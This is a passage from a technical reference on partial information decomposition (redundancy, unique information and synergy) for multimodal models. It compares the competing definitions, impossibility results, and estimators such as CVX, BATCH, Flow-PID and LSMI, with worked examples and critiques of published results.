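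$$I(Y{=}y;X_i) = \sum_{x} p(x\mid y)\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)} - \log_2\frac{1}{p(y\mid x)}\right]$$

They then take the smaller of the two modalities' values and average over the values of the target:

$$R = \sum_y p(y)\,\min_i I(Y{=}y;X_i)$$

Haze and cough have the same statistical relationship to the output of AND, so either one gives the minimum. Redundancy is 0.311 bits, each input's unique information is zero, and synergy is 0.5 bits.

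The definition gives a questionable result for the color-and-size task. A small red shirt is one of four equally likely possibilities, so its surprise is 2 bits. The photo rules out the blue shirts and the text rules out the large ones, and each alone reduces the surprise by 1 bit. The smaller of the two reductions is therefore 1 bit, as it is for the other three kinds of shirt. This makes redundancy 1 bit, leaves nothing unique to either modality, and makes the remaining bit synergy. The task with matching brands has the same values, although in the color-and-size task the photo reveals only the color and the text only the size.

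In *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) argued that the measure does not fully capture redundancy because it compares how much information each modality provides about an outcome without checking whether it is the same information. They proposed what became known as the identity property, which says that if the target consists of the two inputs side by side, redundancy should equal the mutual information between the inputs. Color and size are independent, so their redundancy should be zero.

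### Bertschinger and colleagues' definition

Bertschinger and colleagues base their definition of unique information on decisions. Suppose someone has to choose an action whose payoff depends on the target, and can look at only one modality. The photo has unique information if there is some decision for which seeing the photo gives a higher expected payoff than seeing the text. Whether such a decision exists depends on how the photo and the text each relate to the target, but not on how they relate to each other, because nobody in this comparison sees both. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore assume that the amount of unique information also depends only on each modality's relationship to the target. By the equations, the same must then be true of redundancy, so only synergy can depend on how the two modalities occur together.

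This leads to a search. Let $P$ be the actual joint distribution of the two modalities and the target. Let $\Delta_P$ be the set of all joint distributions $Q$ in which each modality has the same relationship to the target as it does in $P$. Among these, find the distribution in which the modalities together provide the least information about the target. If $I_{\text{least}}$ is that minimum, synergy is whatever the actual distribution provides beyond it:

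$$S = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I_{\text{least}}$$

The first modality's unique information, $U_1$, is the least that it can add once the second is known, under any distribution in $\Delta_P$. $U_2$ is the same with the modalities swapped. Redundancy is the rest of what either modality provides alone:

$$R = I(X_1;Y) - U_1 = I(X_2;Y) - U_2$$

The same $Q$ gives the minimum in all three searches, and each search is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. Later papers call the definition BROJA, after its authors' initials. According to *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014), the definition is equivalent to a formulation by Griffith and Koch.

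For XOR, each input bit is independent of the answer, so the set $\Delta_P$ includes a distribution in which all three bits are independent coin tosses and the inputs provide no information about the answer. The minimum is therefore zero, and synergy is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The other three parts are zero.

AND takes slightly more work. This table shows the actual distribution and the least informative one:

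| Haze | Cough | Output | Actual probability | Least informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In both columns, the output is 0 whenever there is no haze, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when there is haze. The same holds for the cough. But in the last column haze and cough always occur together, so the second sign adds no information and the two provide only 0.311 bits. No distribution in the set can provide less, because each sign provides 0.311 bits by itself. Synergy is therefore 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits, redundancy is 0.311 bits and the unique parts are zero.

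Two independent signs can share information because redundancy concerns the target, not the correlation between the inputs. For example, if a patient has neither sign, the absence of either one is enough to show that the output is 0.

For the color-and-size task, the search is trivial. The target contains both inputs, so fixing each input's relationship to the target fixes the whole distribution, and $\Delta_P$ has only one member. Synergy and redundancy are zero, and each modality has 1 bit of unique information. (A table in Bertschinger and colleagues' paper lists 1 bit of synergy for this task, but that contradicts their own proof.)

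| Task | Definition | Redundancy | Unique to each | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color and size | Williams and Beer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Color and size | Bertschinger and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Color and matching brands | Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Bertschinger and colleagues' values fit the ordinary meaning of the words better, but a definition called shared exclusions is a reasonable alternative. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) discusses this definition, which treats redundancy as the knowledge two observers have in common. If the shirt is red and small, one observer sees that it is red and the other that it is small, so both can conclude that it is red or small. This rules out only the large blue shirt and raises the probability of the correct answer from 1/4 to 1/3. Redundancy is then $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.415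 bits.

Shared knowledge can also mislead. Suppose both inputs of an XOR are 0. The observers then share only the knowledge that at least one input is 0, which lowers the probability of the correct answer from 1/2 to 1/3. The resulting redundancy is −0.585 bits.

### Synergy is not the interaction effect

AND also shows how far information measures can differ from measures based on the output function. In the functional ANOVA of AND with fair, independent inputs, the main effects of haze and cough and their interaction effect are each ±0.25. Each has a variance of 0.0625, so the interaction makes up one third of the variance, whereas synergy makes up 0.5/0.811, or 62%, of the information. Applying EMAP causes no loss of accuracy.

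The variance split counts the two main effects separately, because haze and cough vary independently. Together they account for two thirds of the variance, which leaves one third for the interaction. The information split counts the information that both signs provide only once. Haze and cough each provide 38% of the information, but under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition it is the same 38%, which leaves 62% for synergy. For XOR, the interaction's share of the variance and synergy's share of the information are both 100%, so a test that uses only XOR would not reveal the difference between the two splits.

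The variance share depends on the numbers assigned to the outputs, while the information share depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, so neither percentage is a more accurate version of the other. Changing a model's output labels from 0 and 1 to "healthy" and "ill" leaves its synergy the same, but the variance split requires numbers.

### How much depends on the definition

Williams and Beer's definition and Bertschinger and colleagues' are two of many. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2025) applied nine definitions to one small distribution. In a content moderation version of that distribution, half of all posts are harmless, a quarter have an offensive photo and a harmless caption, and a quarter have a harmless photo and an offensive caption. The photo and caption together provide 1 bit of information about the target, which is whether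 the post is offensive.

| Definitions | Redundancy | Unique to each | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertschinger and colleagues, Williams and Beer, two others | 0.311 | 0 | 0.689 |
| Lyu and colleagues, one other | 0.074 | 0.238 | 0.451 |
| Two others | 0 | 0.311 | 0.377 |
| One other | −0.085 | 0.396 | 0.292 |

Lyu and colleagues object to the zeros in the first row. They argue that an offensive photo is enough to classify a post, while the harmless caption that comes with it is not, so the photo should have some unique information. But on the decision-based view, someone who sees only the photos does exactly as well on average, for any decision, as someone who sees only the captions. The disagreement is over whether "unique" should describe what a modality reveals about particular posts or how useful it is overall.

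Lyu and colleagues' own definition replaces the least informative distribution with one in which the modalities are independent of each other given the target. This avoids a search, but it can produce negative synergy, which their axioms don't exclude. In the last column of the AND table, for example, haze and cough always occur together, so neither provides information that the other doesn't. The formula nevertheless gives each sign 0.23 bits of unique information, so synergy has to be −0.23 bits for the parts to add up to the total information.

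Bertschinger and colleagues prove that a definition gives at least as much synergy and redundancy as theirs if it is continuous, never gives negative parts, and makes unique information depend only on each modality's relationship to the target. For AND, their redundancy of 0.311 bits is also the most that the equations allow, so every definition that meets these conditions must give exactly 0.5 bits of synergy. For other distributions, singling out their definition requires one more assumption, that the modalities' separate relationships to the target are not enough to determine whether there is synergy.

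These are good reasons to prefer Bertschinger and colleagues' definition for two modalities, but a synergy value is still meaningful only if the definition is named. In the moderation example, the same data give from 0.29 to 0.69 bits of synergy, depending on the definition.

### Properties that cannot all hold

With three modalities, there are 18 parts but only seven equations to determine them. There are more kinds of parts because, for example, the same information can be available either from the first modality alone or from the other two together. A larger problem is that some reasonable requirements for the decomposition contradict each other.

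Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved in *Reconsidering unique information* that no decomposition into non-negative parts can satisfy the identity property for three modalities. In their example, each modality is one bit. The first two are independent coin tosses, the third is their XOR, and the target consists of all three. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target contains only 2 bits of information. Any two are also independent, and the target is equivalent to the pair, so by the identity property they have no redundant information about it. The three modalities would then provide 1 bit each with no overlap, for a total of 3 bits, which is more than the target contains. Bertschinger and colleagues' definition satisfies the identity property for two modalities, so it can't be extended to three within Williams and Beer's framework.

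One response is to drop the rule that the parts add up to the whole, as *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) proposes for systems of three variables. Matthias and colleagues reply that the result is no longer a decomposition of the mutual information. If redundancy and unique information don't add up to the information a modality provides, at least one of them is mislabeled.

Changing the rule for adding the parts can't solve the problem in general. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, construct two systems with three inputs and a target of three bits. In both systems, each target bit is available from one input alone or from the other two together, but not from either of those two alone. Both systems therefore have the same three parts, of 1 bit each. The inputs provide 3 bits in total in the first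 system, where the target bits are independent, but only 2 bits in the second, where the third target bit is the XOR of the first two. No formula can recover the total from the parts, because the parts don't capture how the target bits relate to each other.

A different contradiction already arises with two modalities. Matthias and colleagues consider three properties that ordinary mutual information has:

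- No part is negative.
- Relabeling the values of a variable changes nothing.
- The parts obey a chain rule: redundancy about a two-part target equals the redundancy about one component plus the redundancy about the other once the first is known.

Let the inputs be two independent fair bits, and let the target consist of the first input and the XOR of both. The second input provides no information about the first, so the redundancy for the first part of the target is zero. Once the first input is known, it can't provide anything more about the XOR, so the redundancy for the second part is also zero. The total redundancy is therefore 0 bits.

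In the opposite order, the XOR comes first. Neither input alone provides information about the XOR, so the redundancy is zero. Once the XOR is known, each input determines the first input, so they share 1 bit about it. Reordering the components therefore changes the total redundancy from 0 to 1 bit, which contradicts the second property.

Any two of the three properties are compatible, so each definition has to sacrifice something:

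| Definition | Never negative | Chain rule | Identity property | More than two modalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, for two | No |
| Shared exclusions | No | Yes | No | Yes |

All three definitions give the same result when a label is changed, for example from "ill" to "1", as any definition of information should. Matthias and colleagues consider this the hardest property to give up.

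### Consequences for two modalities

Bertschinger and colleagues' definition gives a consistent, non-negative decomposition for two modalities, so none of these proofs rules one out. The contradiction with the identity property arises only with three or more inputs. The mutual informations and the difference $S - R$ are the same for every decomposition that satisfies the three equations, so a finding that synergy exceeds redundancy holds for all of them.

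With three modalities, researchers can still treat two as one, for example by asking what text provides that video and audio together do not. Bertschinger and colleagues show that adding another modality to the comparison never increases this unique information. But the amounts of synergy and unique information depend on how the inputs are grouped into modalities. In the XOR task, synergy is 1 bit when the image contains one bit and the text the other. If the image also displays the text's bit, as a screenshot of the question might, synergy drops to zero and the whole bit becomes unique to the image.

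The missing chain rule is a limitation even with two modalities, because a part of the decomposition can be smaller for a detailed target than for a simpler one. Rauh and colleagues point out that the inputs of XOR have 1 bit of synergy about the answer, but none about a target made up of the answer and both inputs. That target is equivalent to the two inputs together, so each input has 1 bit of unique information about it.

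This matters when the target is a model's own output. Suppose one model receives an image bit and a text bit and outputs only "different" or "same". A second model receives the same inputs but outputs both bits before its verdict. With the whole output as the target, the first model has 1 bit of synergy and the second has none, although both compared the bits correctly. For the same reason, the synergy about each word of an answer does not generally add up to the synergy about the whole answer.

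## Estimating the information components from real inputs

Bertschinger and colleagues' definition starts from the joint probability distribution of two inputs and a target. If each of the three is a single bit, this distribution is a table of eight probabilities. For photographs and captions, nobody knows the distribution, and even a large dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs.

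Counting how often each combination of inputs and label occurs is not enough to estimate the information components. If every photo and every caption appears only once in a dataset, each of them determines its label within that dataset. The counts would imply that all the information about the label is redundant, even if the labels had been assigned at random. An estimator therefore has to simplify the inputs or make assumptions about the distribution.

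### CVX

Liang and colleagues introduced two estimators. CVX, named after convex optimization, requires inputs with few possible values, so it starts by grouping them:

1. Convert each image and each text into a list of numerical features.
2. Sort the images into clusters with similar features, and do the same for the texts. Liang and colleagues typically use 20 clusters per modality.
3. Count how often each combination of image cluster, text cluster and label occurs.
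4. Consider all joint distributions that keep the image-label and text-label frequencies, and find the one in which the clusters leave the most uncertainty about the label.
5. Calculate redundancy, uniqueness and synergy from this distribution and the actual one.

Step 4 carries out the search in the definition, because maximizing uncertainty minimizes information. Standard software can solve it when the two inputs and the target each have up to about 100 possible values. With 100 values each, there are a million unknown probabilities.

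The solution is exact for the clusters but not for the original inputs. Clustering discards information and can also turn one component into another. Suppose an image and a text each reveal a one-bit answer, but clustering puts each of them in the wrong group 10% of the time, independently. Each cluster then provides 0.53 bits, and the two together provide 0.74 bits, because the answer is more certain when the clusters agree. The original inputs had 1 bit of redundancy and no synergy, but the clusters have 0.53 bits of redundancy and 0.21 bits of synergy.

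Using more clusters preserves more detail but leaves fewer examples for each combination, and information calculated from counts is too high on average when examples are scarce. For $a$ input combinations, $b$ target values and $N$ examples, a standard approximation of the excess is

$$\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

In one application, Liang and colleagues used data from 209 patients with pancreatic cancer, with tissue images and genetic data each grouped into three clusters and survival time divided into four categories. Even if the inputs were useless for predicting survival, their nine combinations would appear to provide about 0.08 bits of information. At least half of this would count as synergy, because the table for both modalities together has far more cells than the table for either one. The reported total was 0.29 bits, including 0.15 bits of synergy.

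### BATCH

BATCH avoids clustering by using neural networks, and researchers have since applied it to 26 large vision-language models. It works as follows:

1. Train three classifiers to predict the target, one from each modality and one from both. Then leave them unchanged.
2. Draw a batch of 256 examples and set up a table with a row for each image, a column for each text and a layer for each target value.
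3. Have another neural network fill the table with positive weights, based on how well the features of each image and text match for each target value.
4. Rescale the rows and columns in turn until the target probabilities for each image and each text agree with the single-modality classifiers. This procedure is called Sinkhorn's algorithm.
5. Calculate how much information the images and texts in the table jointly provide about the target, and adjust the network to reduce it.
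6. Repeat with new batches until training converges.

The table can pair any image with any text in the batch, just as the definition allows distributions other than the real one. Synergy is the information the combined classifier extracts from the real pairs, minus the minimum the search finds.

The estimates depend on how accurate the classifiers are. Liang and colleagues point out that a weak combined classifier makes synergy too low and leaves the other components unchanged. A weak single-modality classifier can make synergy too high. If the image alone determines the answer, but only the combined classifier learns to recognize this, BATCH will count the image's unique information as synergy. The search also considers only pairings within a batch, so it may miss the true minimum.

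### Synthetic tests of CVX and BATCH

Both estimators reproduced the exact components of AND, OR and XOR to two decimal places. These are fixed cases with inputs that are already discrete, so they test the search but not the handling of real images or text.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the estimates followed gradual changes in the components. They generated two overlapping clouds of points, treated the horizontal and vertical coordinates as modalities, and used the cloud each point belonged to as the target. They then rotated the line between the clouds' centers. When the line was horizontal, CVX estimated that most of the information was unique to the horizontal coordinate. The redundancy and synergy estimates peaked at 45 degrees, where both coordinates are equally informative. This is the expected pattern, but there were no independently calculated values to compare the estimates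 with.

For a harder test, they generated ten datasets from random hidden vectors. One vector influenced both inputs, and each input also had a private vector of its own. The label depended on different vectors or parts of vectors, which was meant to produce different mixtures of the components. Here are four of the datasets, with values in bits:

| Label depends on | Component | Nominal value | CVX | BATCH |
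|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vector | Redundancy | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| | Synergy | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First private vector | Unique to first input | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| | Synergy | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Both private vectors | Redundancy | 0 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| | Synergy | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Both private vectors and half of the shared one | Redundancy | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| | Synergy | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

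The nominal values, which the paper calls the truth, are not exact, so the two estimators may be missing less information than they seem to. Liang and colleagues derived the nominal totals from the accuracy of the best model they trained, using a formula that gives an upper bound. For an accuracy of 75%, this bound is $\log_2 0.75 + 1 = 0.585$ bits. If no model could do better than 75% on a balanced yes-or-no label, the inputs would provide between 0.19 and 0.5 bits. The total is 0.19 bits if all examples are equally uncertain, and 0.5 bits if half are certain and the rest are coin tosses. For the shared vector, the totals of 0.21 bits from CVX and 0.33 bits from BATCH are both within this range.

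The division into components is also questionable. The label is 1 if an average of transformed features exceeds a threshold, which is not an XOR. In the simplest case, the label is 1 when the sum of two independent Gaussian numbers, one from each input, is positive. Either number alone then provides 0.28 bits about the label. Under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, those 0.28 bits are redundant and the remaining 0.72 bits are synergy. The redundancy that both estimators found for the two private vectors may therefore be real.

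BATCH tracks differences in synergy well. In the five datasets with nominal synergy, its estimates are between 22% and 28% of the nominal values, and in the other five they are zero. This suggests that BATCH can be used to compare synergy across similar datasets even if its absolute values are wrong.

The two estimators can disagree widely on real data. Liang and colleagues applied both to VQA 2.0, which contains questions about photographs, and to CLEVR, which contains questions about computer-generated scenes:

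| Dataset | Estimator | Total | Synergy | Synergy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | CVX | 6.58 | 4.92 | 75% |
| VQA 2.0 | BATCH | 0.49 | 0.16 | 33% |
| CLEVR | CVX | 6.19 | 5.16 | 83% |
| CLEVR | BATCH | 0.06 | 0.03 | 50% |

According to the paper, only questions with yes-or-no answers were kept. Such an answer contains at most 1 bit, so the CVX totals, which exceed 1 bit, are impossible, and either the calculation or the description must be wrong. Liang and colleagues recommend using the estimates mainly to see which component is largest. Both estimators give synergy as the largest component here, but they disagree on its share.

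### Thin-PID and Flow-PID

Two newer estimators take advantage of Gaussian distributions, for which information has exact formulas. Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, introduced Thin-PID for data in which each modality is jointly Gaussian with the target. Each modality is then a linear function of the target plus noise:

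$$X_1 = H_1Y + n_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2Y + n_2$$

Each modality's relationship to the target fixes $H_1$, $H_2$ and the distribution of each noise term. Only the correlation between the two noise terms remains free, so Thin-PID searches for the correlation at which the modalities jointly provide the least information about the target. Zhao and colleagues also settle an open question by proving that restricting the search to Gaussian joint distributions doesn't change the answer.

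For example, suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature, and the errors of each have the same variance as the temperature itself. Each thermometer alone provides 0.5 bits, all of it redundant. Synergy depends on how the errors are correlated:

| Correlation of errors | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

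Negatively correlated errors tend to cancel out, so the two readings together are especially informative. If the correlation is 1, the readings are identical and the second adds no information.

Zhao and colleagues tested Thin-PID on this kind of example, changing the components gradually and comparing the results with exact values. With two-dimensional inputs, Thin-PID's errors were below $10^{-12}$, while those of an earlier Gaussian algorithm were above $10^{-8}$. Thin-PID was also over ten times faster when both modalities had more than 100 dimensions. Errors this small are possible only when the algorithm is given the exact distribution, so these tests don't measure the error of estimating that distribution from data.

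Flow-PID extends Thin-PID to data that aren't Gaussian. It trains a normalizing flow, which is a reversible neural network, for each modality and for the target, so that each transformed modality and the transformed target are as close to jointly Gaussian as possible. Thin-PID then calculates the components from the transformed data. Reversible transformations preserve all information, so any error comes from an imperfect Gaussian fit or too few examples.

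To test Flow-PID, Zhao and colleagues distorted Gaussian data by taking cubes and cube roots, which leaves the true components unchanged. These are three of the six settings:

| Dimensions of the inputs | | Redundancy | Unique to first | Unique to second | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | True | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| | Estimated | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 100 and 60 | True | 5.71 | 1.01 | 0 | 0.57 |
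| | Estimated | 4.34 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 256 and 256 | True | 7.85 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| | Estimated | 3.79 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.36 |

Flow-PID underestimated synergy by 22% to 60% across the six settings. Synergy was at most 14% of the true total in these settings, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate Flow-PID is on strongly synergistic data.

Flow-PID usually came closer than BATCH to the nominal values on Liang and colleagues' ten datasets. It estimated 0.51 bits of redundancy for the shared vector and 0.30 bits of synergy for the two private vectors. Zhao and colleagues conclude that Flow-PID is more accurate, but the nominal values are too unreliable to establish this.

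Yes-or-no labels pose a more basic problem, because no reversible transformation can turn a variable with two values into a Gaussian variable, which has infinitely many. As a result, Flow-PID's total can exceed 1 bit, the most information such a label can contain. The total is 1.24 bits for yes-or-no questions from VQA 2.0. For UR-FUNNY, a dataset for detecting humor in videos, it ranges from 1.26 to 1.45 bits, depending on the pair of modalities.

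Zhao and colleagues present these larger totals as an advantage, noting that BATCH often estimates less than 0.5 bits in datasets where models exceed 75% accuracy. But 75% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no label can be reached with as little as 0.19 bits.

### LSMI

CVX, BATCH and Flow-PID describe a whole dataset. LSMI, which Yang, Wang and Hu (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level*, introduced, estimates the components for each example. It uses a different definition, based on the surprise of an input before and after the target is known:

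$$h(x) = -\log p(x), \qquad h(x\mid y) = -\log p(x\mid y)$$

The difference $h(x) - h(x\mid y)$ is the information that the input provides about the target in this example. It is negative if the input is misleading. Redundancy takes the smaller surprise at each stage:

$$r = \min\big(h(x_1),h(x_2)\big) - \min\big(h(x_1\mid y),h(x_2\mid y)\big)$$

LSMI trains a small model for each modality to estimate $h(x)$, and uses classifiers to estimate the information that each modality provides alone and that the two provide together. The decomposition equations then give the unique information and synergy for each example. Averaging these values over the examples gives values for the dataset.

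LSMI is much faster than BATCH when there are many classes, because BATCH needs a table layer for each class. On Food-101, which has 101 classes, Yang and colleagues measured about 8 minutes for LSMI and over 16 hours for BATCH. On UR-FUNNY, which has two classes, LSMI took about 8 minutes and BATCH about 28.

The definition gives different results from Bertschinger and colleagues' even in simple cases. For OR with two independent fair bits, it gives 0.56 bits of redundancy, −0.25 bits unique to each input and 0.75 bits of synergy, while theirs gives 0.31, 0 and 0.50 bits. Yang and colleagues use Bertschinger and colleagues' values as the truth, and LSMI's estimates match them almost exactly. This is probably because Yang and colleagues added random noise to the bits, which makes it partly random which input has the smaller surprise.

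For continuous inputs, the formula has a more serious flaw, because $p(x)$ is a probability density and depends on the units. Multiplying all of an input's features by 10 raises both of its surprises by the same amount. This doesn't change the information the input provides, but it can change which input has the smaller surprise. Suppose an image determines a one-bit answer and the text is irrelevant:

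| Input with the smaller surprise | Redundancy | Unique to image | Unique to text | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Image | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The first row is clearly right, but rescaling the features alone can produce the second. More generally, an input that always has the smaller surprise gets exactly zero unique information. This may be why LSMI found 0.000 for the second modality in all nine models that Yang and colleagues compared on one dataset of sounds and videos. Putting the features on a common scale would make the results reproducible but still dependent on the scale chosen.

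Yang and colleagues also varied the amount of synergy, using Gaussian inputs with seven correlations from −1 to 1. LSMI's estimates were close to the true values, while CVX and BATCH showed similar trends but were less accurate. However, both inputs had the same distribution and scale, so the test could not reveal the problem with units. In another test, they mixed examples of different types in preset proportions, such as one quarter unique and three quarters synergistic, and LSMI was again the most accurate.

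### Using the label or the prediction as the target

To apply any of these estimators to a model instead of a dataset, only the target has to change. Liang and colleagues run a trained model on the validation examples, replace each true label with the model's prediction and apply the estimator again.

The totals for a dataset and a model are not directly comparable. If the two clouds of points in the rotation test almost coincide, a point's coordinates provide nearly 0 bits about its label, which is the cloud it came from. But a linear classifier still divides the plane in two, and the coordinates provide 1 bit about its prediction because they completely determine it. CVX estimates about 0.94 bits for the prediction, with the rest lost to binning near the boundary.

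Liang and colleagues found that totals for models were consistently higher than totals for datasets. This is expected because labels contain noise and a trained classifier's predictions usually don't. A high total doesn't mean that a model is accurate.

Using predictions as the target provides a check on the estimates. If a model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, the components must add up to the entropy of its predictions, which is easy to calculate. For an early-fusion model trained on the shared-vector dataset, the components add up to only 0.53 bits. If the model predicted both answers about equally often, the entropy would be about 1 bit, so the estimator missed almost half of the information.

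### Missing inputs

Researchers often estimate the components only from examples that have both modalities. This is safe if values are missing purely by chance, but not if one modality affects whether the other is available. For example, a doctor might order a scan mainly for patients with alarming symptoms.

*ICYM2I* (2025) examines this problem with logical functions of two bits. The second input and the target are missing 20% of the time when the first input is 0 and 80% of the time when it is 1, so half the examples are incomplete. The first input is 0 in four out of five complete examples.

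For XOR, this bias creates unique information that doesn't exist in the full data. When the first input is usually 0, the answer usually equals the second input:

| Examples used | Unique to second input | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1 |
| Complete only | 0.28 | 0.72 |

Collecting more data with the same bias would not help. Giving more weight to complete examples of kinds that are often incomplete would recover the right values in this case, but this requires knowing or estimating the probability that an example is complete.

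### More than two modalities

For datasets with video, audio and text, Liang and colleagues estimate the components separately for each pair of modalities. This avoids the unsolved problem of decomposing information from three inputs, but it misses information that only appears when all three are combined. For example, if the answer is the XOR of three independent bits, one from each modality, every component is zero for every pair.

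The pairs do offer another check on an estimator. Redundancy plus a modality's unique information is what that modality provides alone, so the sum shouldn't depend on the other modality in the pair. For audio in UR-FUNNY, the published estimates give:

| Audio paired with | BATCH | Flow-PID |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.02 | 1.17 |
| Text | 0.02 | 0.03 |

BATCH passes the check, but Flow-PID fails it badly. Flow-PID learns transformations of the target and the two modalities, so a poor fit can affect each pair differently.

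Averaging unique information over pairs of modalities can also obscure which modality it belongs to. For MOSEI, a dataset of opinion videos, Liang and colleagues report 0.49 bits unique to the "first modality", which they identify as language. This is the average of 0.04, 0.70 and 0.74 bits from the three pairs, but the first modality is audio in one pair and video in the other two. The pairwise estimates attribute 1 bit to video alone and only about 0.3 bits to text alone. Papers should therefore report unique information separately for each pair and name the modality.

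## What a score must satisfy to track degrees of interaction

Most of the measures described so far can tell XOR from a model that copies one of its inputs. Showing that one model interacts more than another, or that a training method increases interaction, is harder. An interaction score that tracks degrees should meet seven requirements:

1. The score is zero when the model's output is additive, and only then.
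2. The score rises when the interaction effect grows and everything else stays the same.
3. Interaction effects with opposite signs don't cancel out.
4. Scores mean the same thing for different models.
5. Researchers state which output scale and which masking method they used.
6. The sampling error is smaller than the differences that researchers draw conclusions from.
7. The score remains valid for three or more modalities.

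These requirements concern the function a model computes, not the difficulty of its task. A score could therefore meet them all without increasing when questions require more reasoning steps.

### A model with adjustable interaction

A model simple enough to work out by hand shows how differently the existing scores behave. The calculation is this reference's own. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1, and let the output be

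$$f = (1-\lambda)x_1 + \lambda x_1x_2$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the model copies the first input. At $\lambda = 1$ its output shows only whether the two inputs agree, which makes it a version of XOR.

Mean masking replaces a masked input with its average, 0. The output is then $(1-\lambda)x_1$ with the first input alone, and 0 with the second alone or with neither. The second difference is $\lambda x_1x_2$, which has size $\lambda$ for every example. The first input alone contributes $1-\lambda$ in size, and the second alone contributes nothing. Per-example InterSHAP is therefore $\lambda/(\lambda + 1 - \lambda) = \lambda$.

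The variances of the two effects are $\lambda^2$ and $(1-\lambda)^2$, so the interaction's share of the variance is $\lambda^2/(\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2)$.

Synergy requires a target. Suppose the model draws its prediction $Y$ at random, answering 1 with probability $(1+f)/2$:

| | $x_2 = +1$ | $x_2 = -1$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = +1$ | 1 | $1-\lambda$ | $1-\lambda/2$ |
| $x_1 = -1$ | 0 | $\lambda$ | $\lambda/2$ |
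| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The second input alone leaves both answers equally likely, so it provides no information. Redundancy is then zero in every decomposition without negative parts, and synergy is whatever the two inputs provide beyond the first alone. Let $h(p)$ be the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$. Both inputs together provide $1-h(\lambda)/2$ bits and the first alone provides $1-h(\lambda/2)$, so

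$$S = h(\lambda/2) - \tfrac{1}{2}h(\lambda)$$

For EMAP, let the correct answer be the sign of $f$. Removing the interaction leaves $(1-\lambda)x_1$. Below $\lambda = 0.5$, $f$ has the same sign as $x_1$, so no answer changes. Above 0.5, $f$ has the same sign as $x_1x_2$, which matches the sign of $x_1$ half the time, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

| $\lambda$ | Per-example InterSHAP | Variance share | Synergy | Accuracy lost under EMAP |
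|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 10% | 0.14 bits | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.31 bits | Undefined, since $f$ is sometimes 0 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 90% | 0.55 bits | 50 points |

None of the scores falls as $\lambda$ rises, but they change by different amounts. When $\lambda$ goes from 0.25 to 0.5, InterSHAP doubles while the variance share grows fivefold. Saying that one model has "twice as much" interaction as another is therefore meaningless unless the score is specified.

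Synergy also depends on whether the model outputs the more likely answer or samples one. If it always outputs the more likely answer, synergy jumps from 0 to 1 bit at $\lambda = 0.5$, much as EMAP's result does.

Wenderoth and colleagues tested whether InterSHAP tracks degrees of interaction in trained networks, using labels based on sums of hidden features. The scores followed the expected order: 2.3% and 2.6% when the label depended on one modality, 7.1% and 9.7% for two mixtures, and 15.1% for the dataset designed to have the most synergy. But the label is 1 whenever a sum exceeds 0.5, so a model with additive logits could reproduce it, and the measured interaction may come partly from the probability scale. The test also can't show whether 15.1% is the right amount, because nobody knows how much interaction these networks had.

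### Additive models

Swift and colleagues checked that InterSHAP gives zero for an additive model, which they built by summing separate risk scores from tissue images and gene expression. The InterSHAP score was below $10^{-15}$, which is rounding error. EMAP doesn't fully meet the requirement, because it shows no loss for many models with interactions between modalities.

Synergy fails this requirement because an additive model can have substantial synergy. Let the output be $(x_1+x_2)/2$, with the prediction again drawn at random. The probability of predicting 1 is 1 when both inputs are +1, 0 when both are −1, and one half otherwise. The two inputs together provide 0.5 bits about the prediction, and each alone provides 0.19 bits. Under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, synergy is 0.31 bits, the same as in the adjustable model at $\lambda = 0.5$. Every decomposition without negative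 parts gives at least 0.12 bits of synergy. Synergy correctly describes what someone can learn about the prediction from both inputs, but it doesn't measure whether the model is additive.

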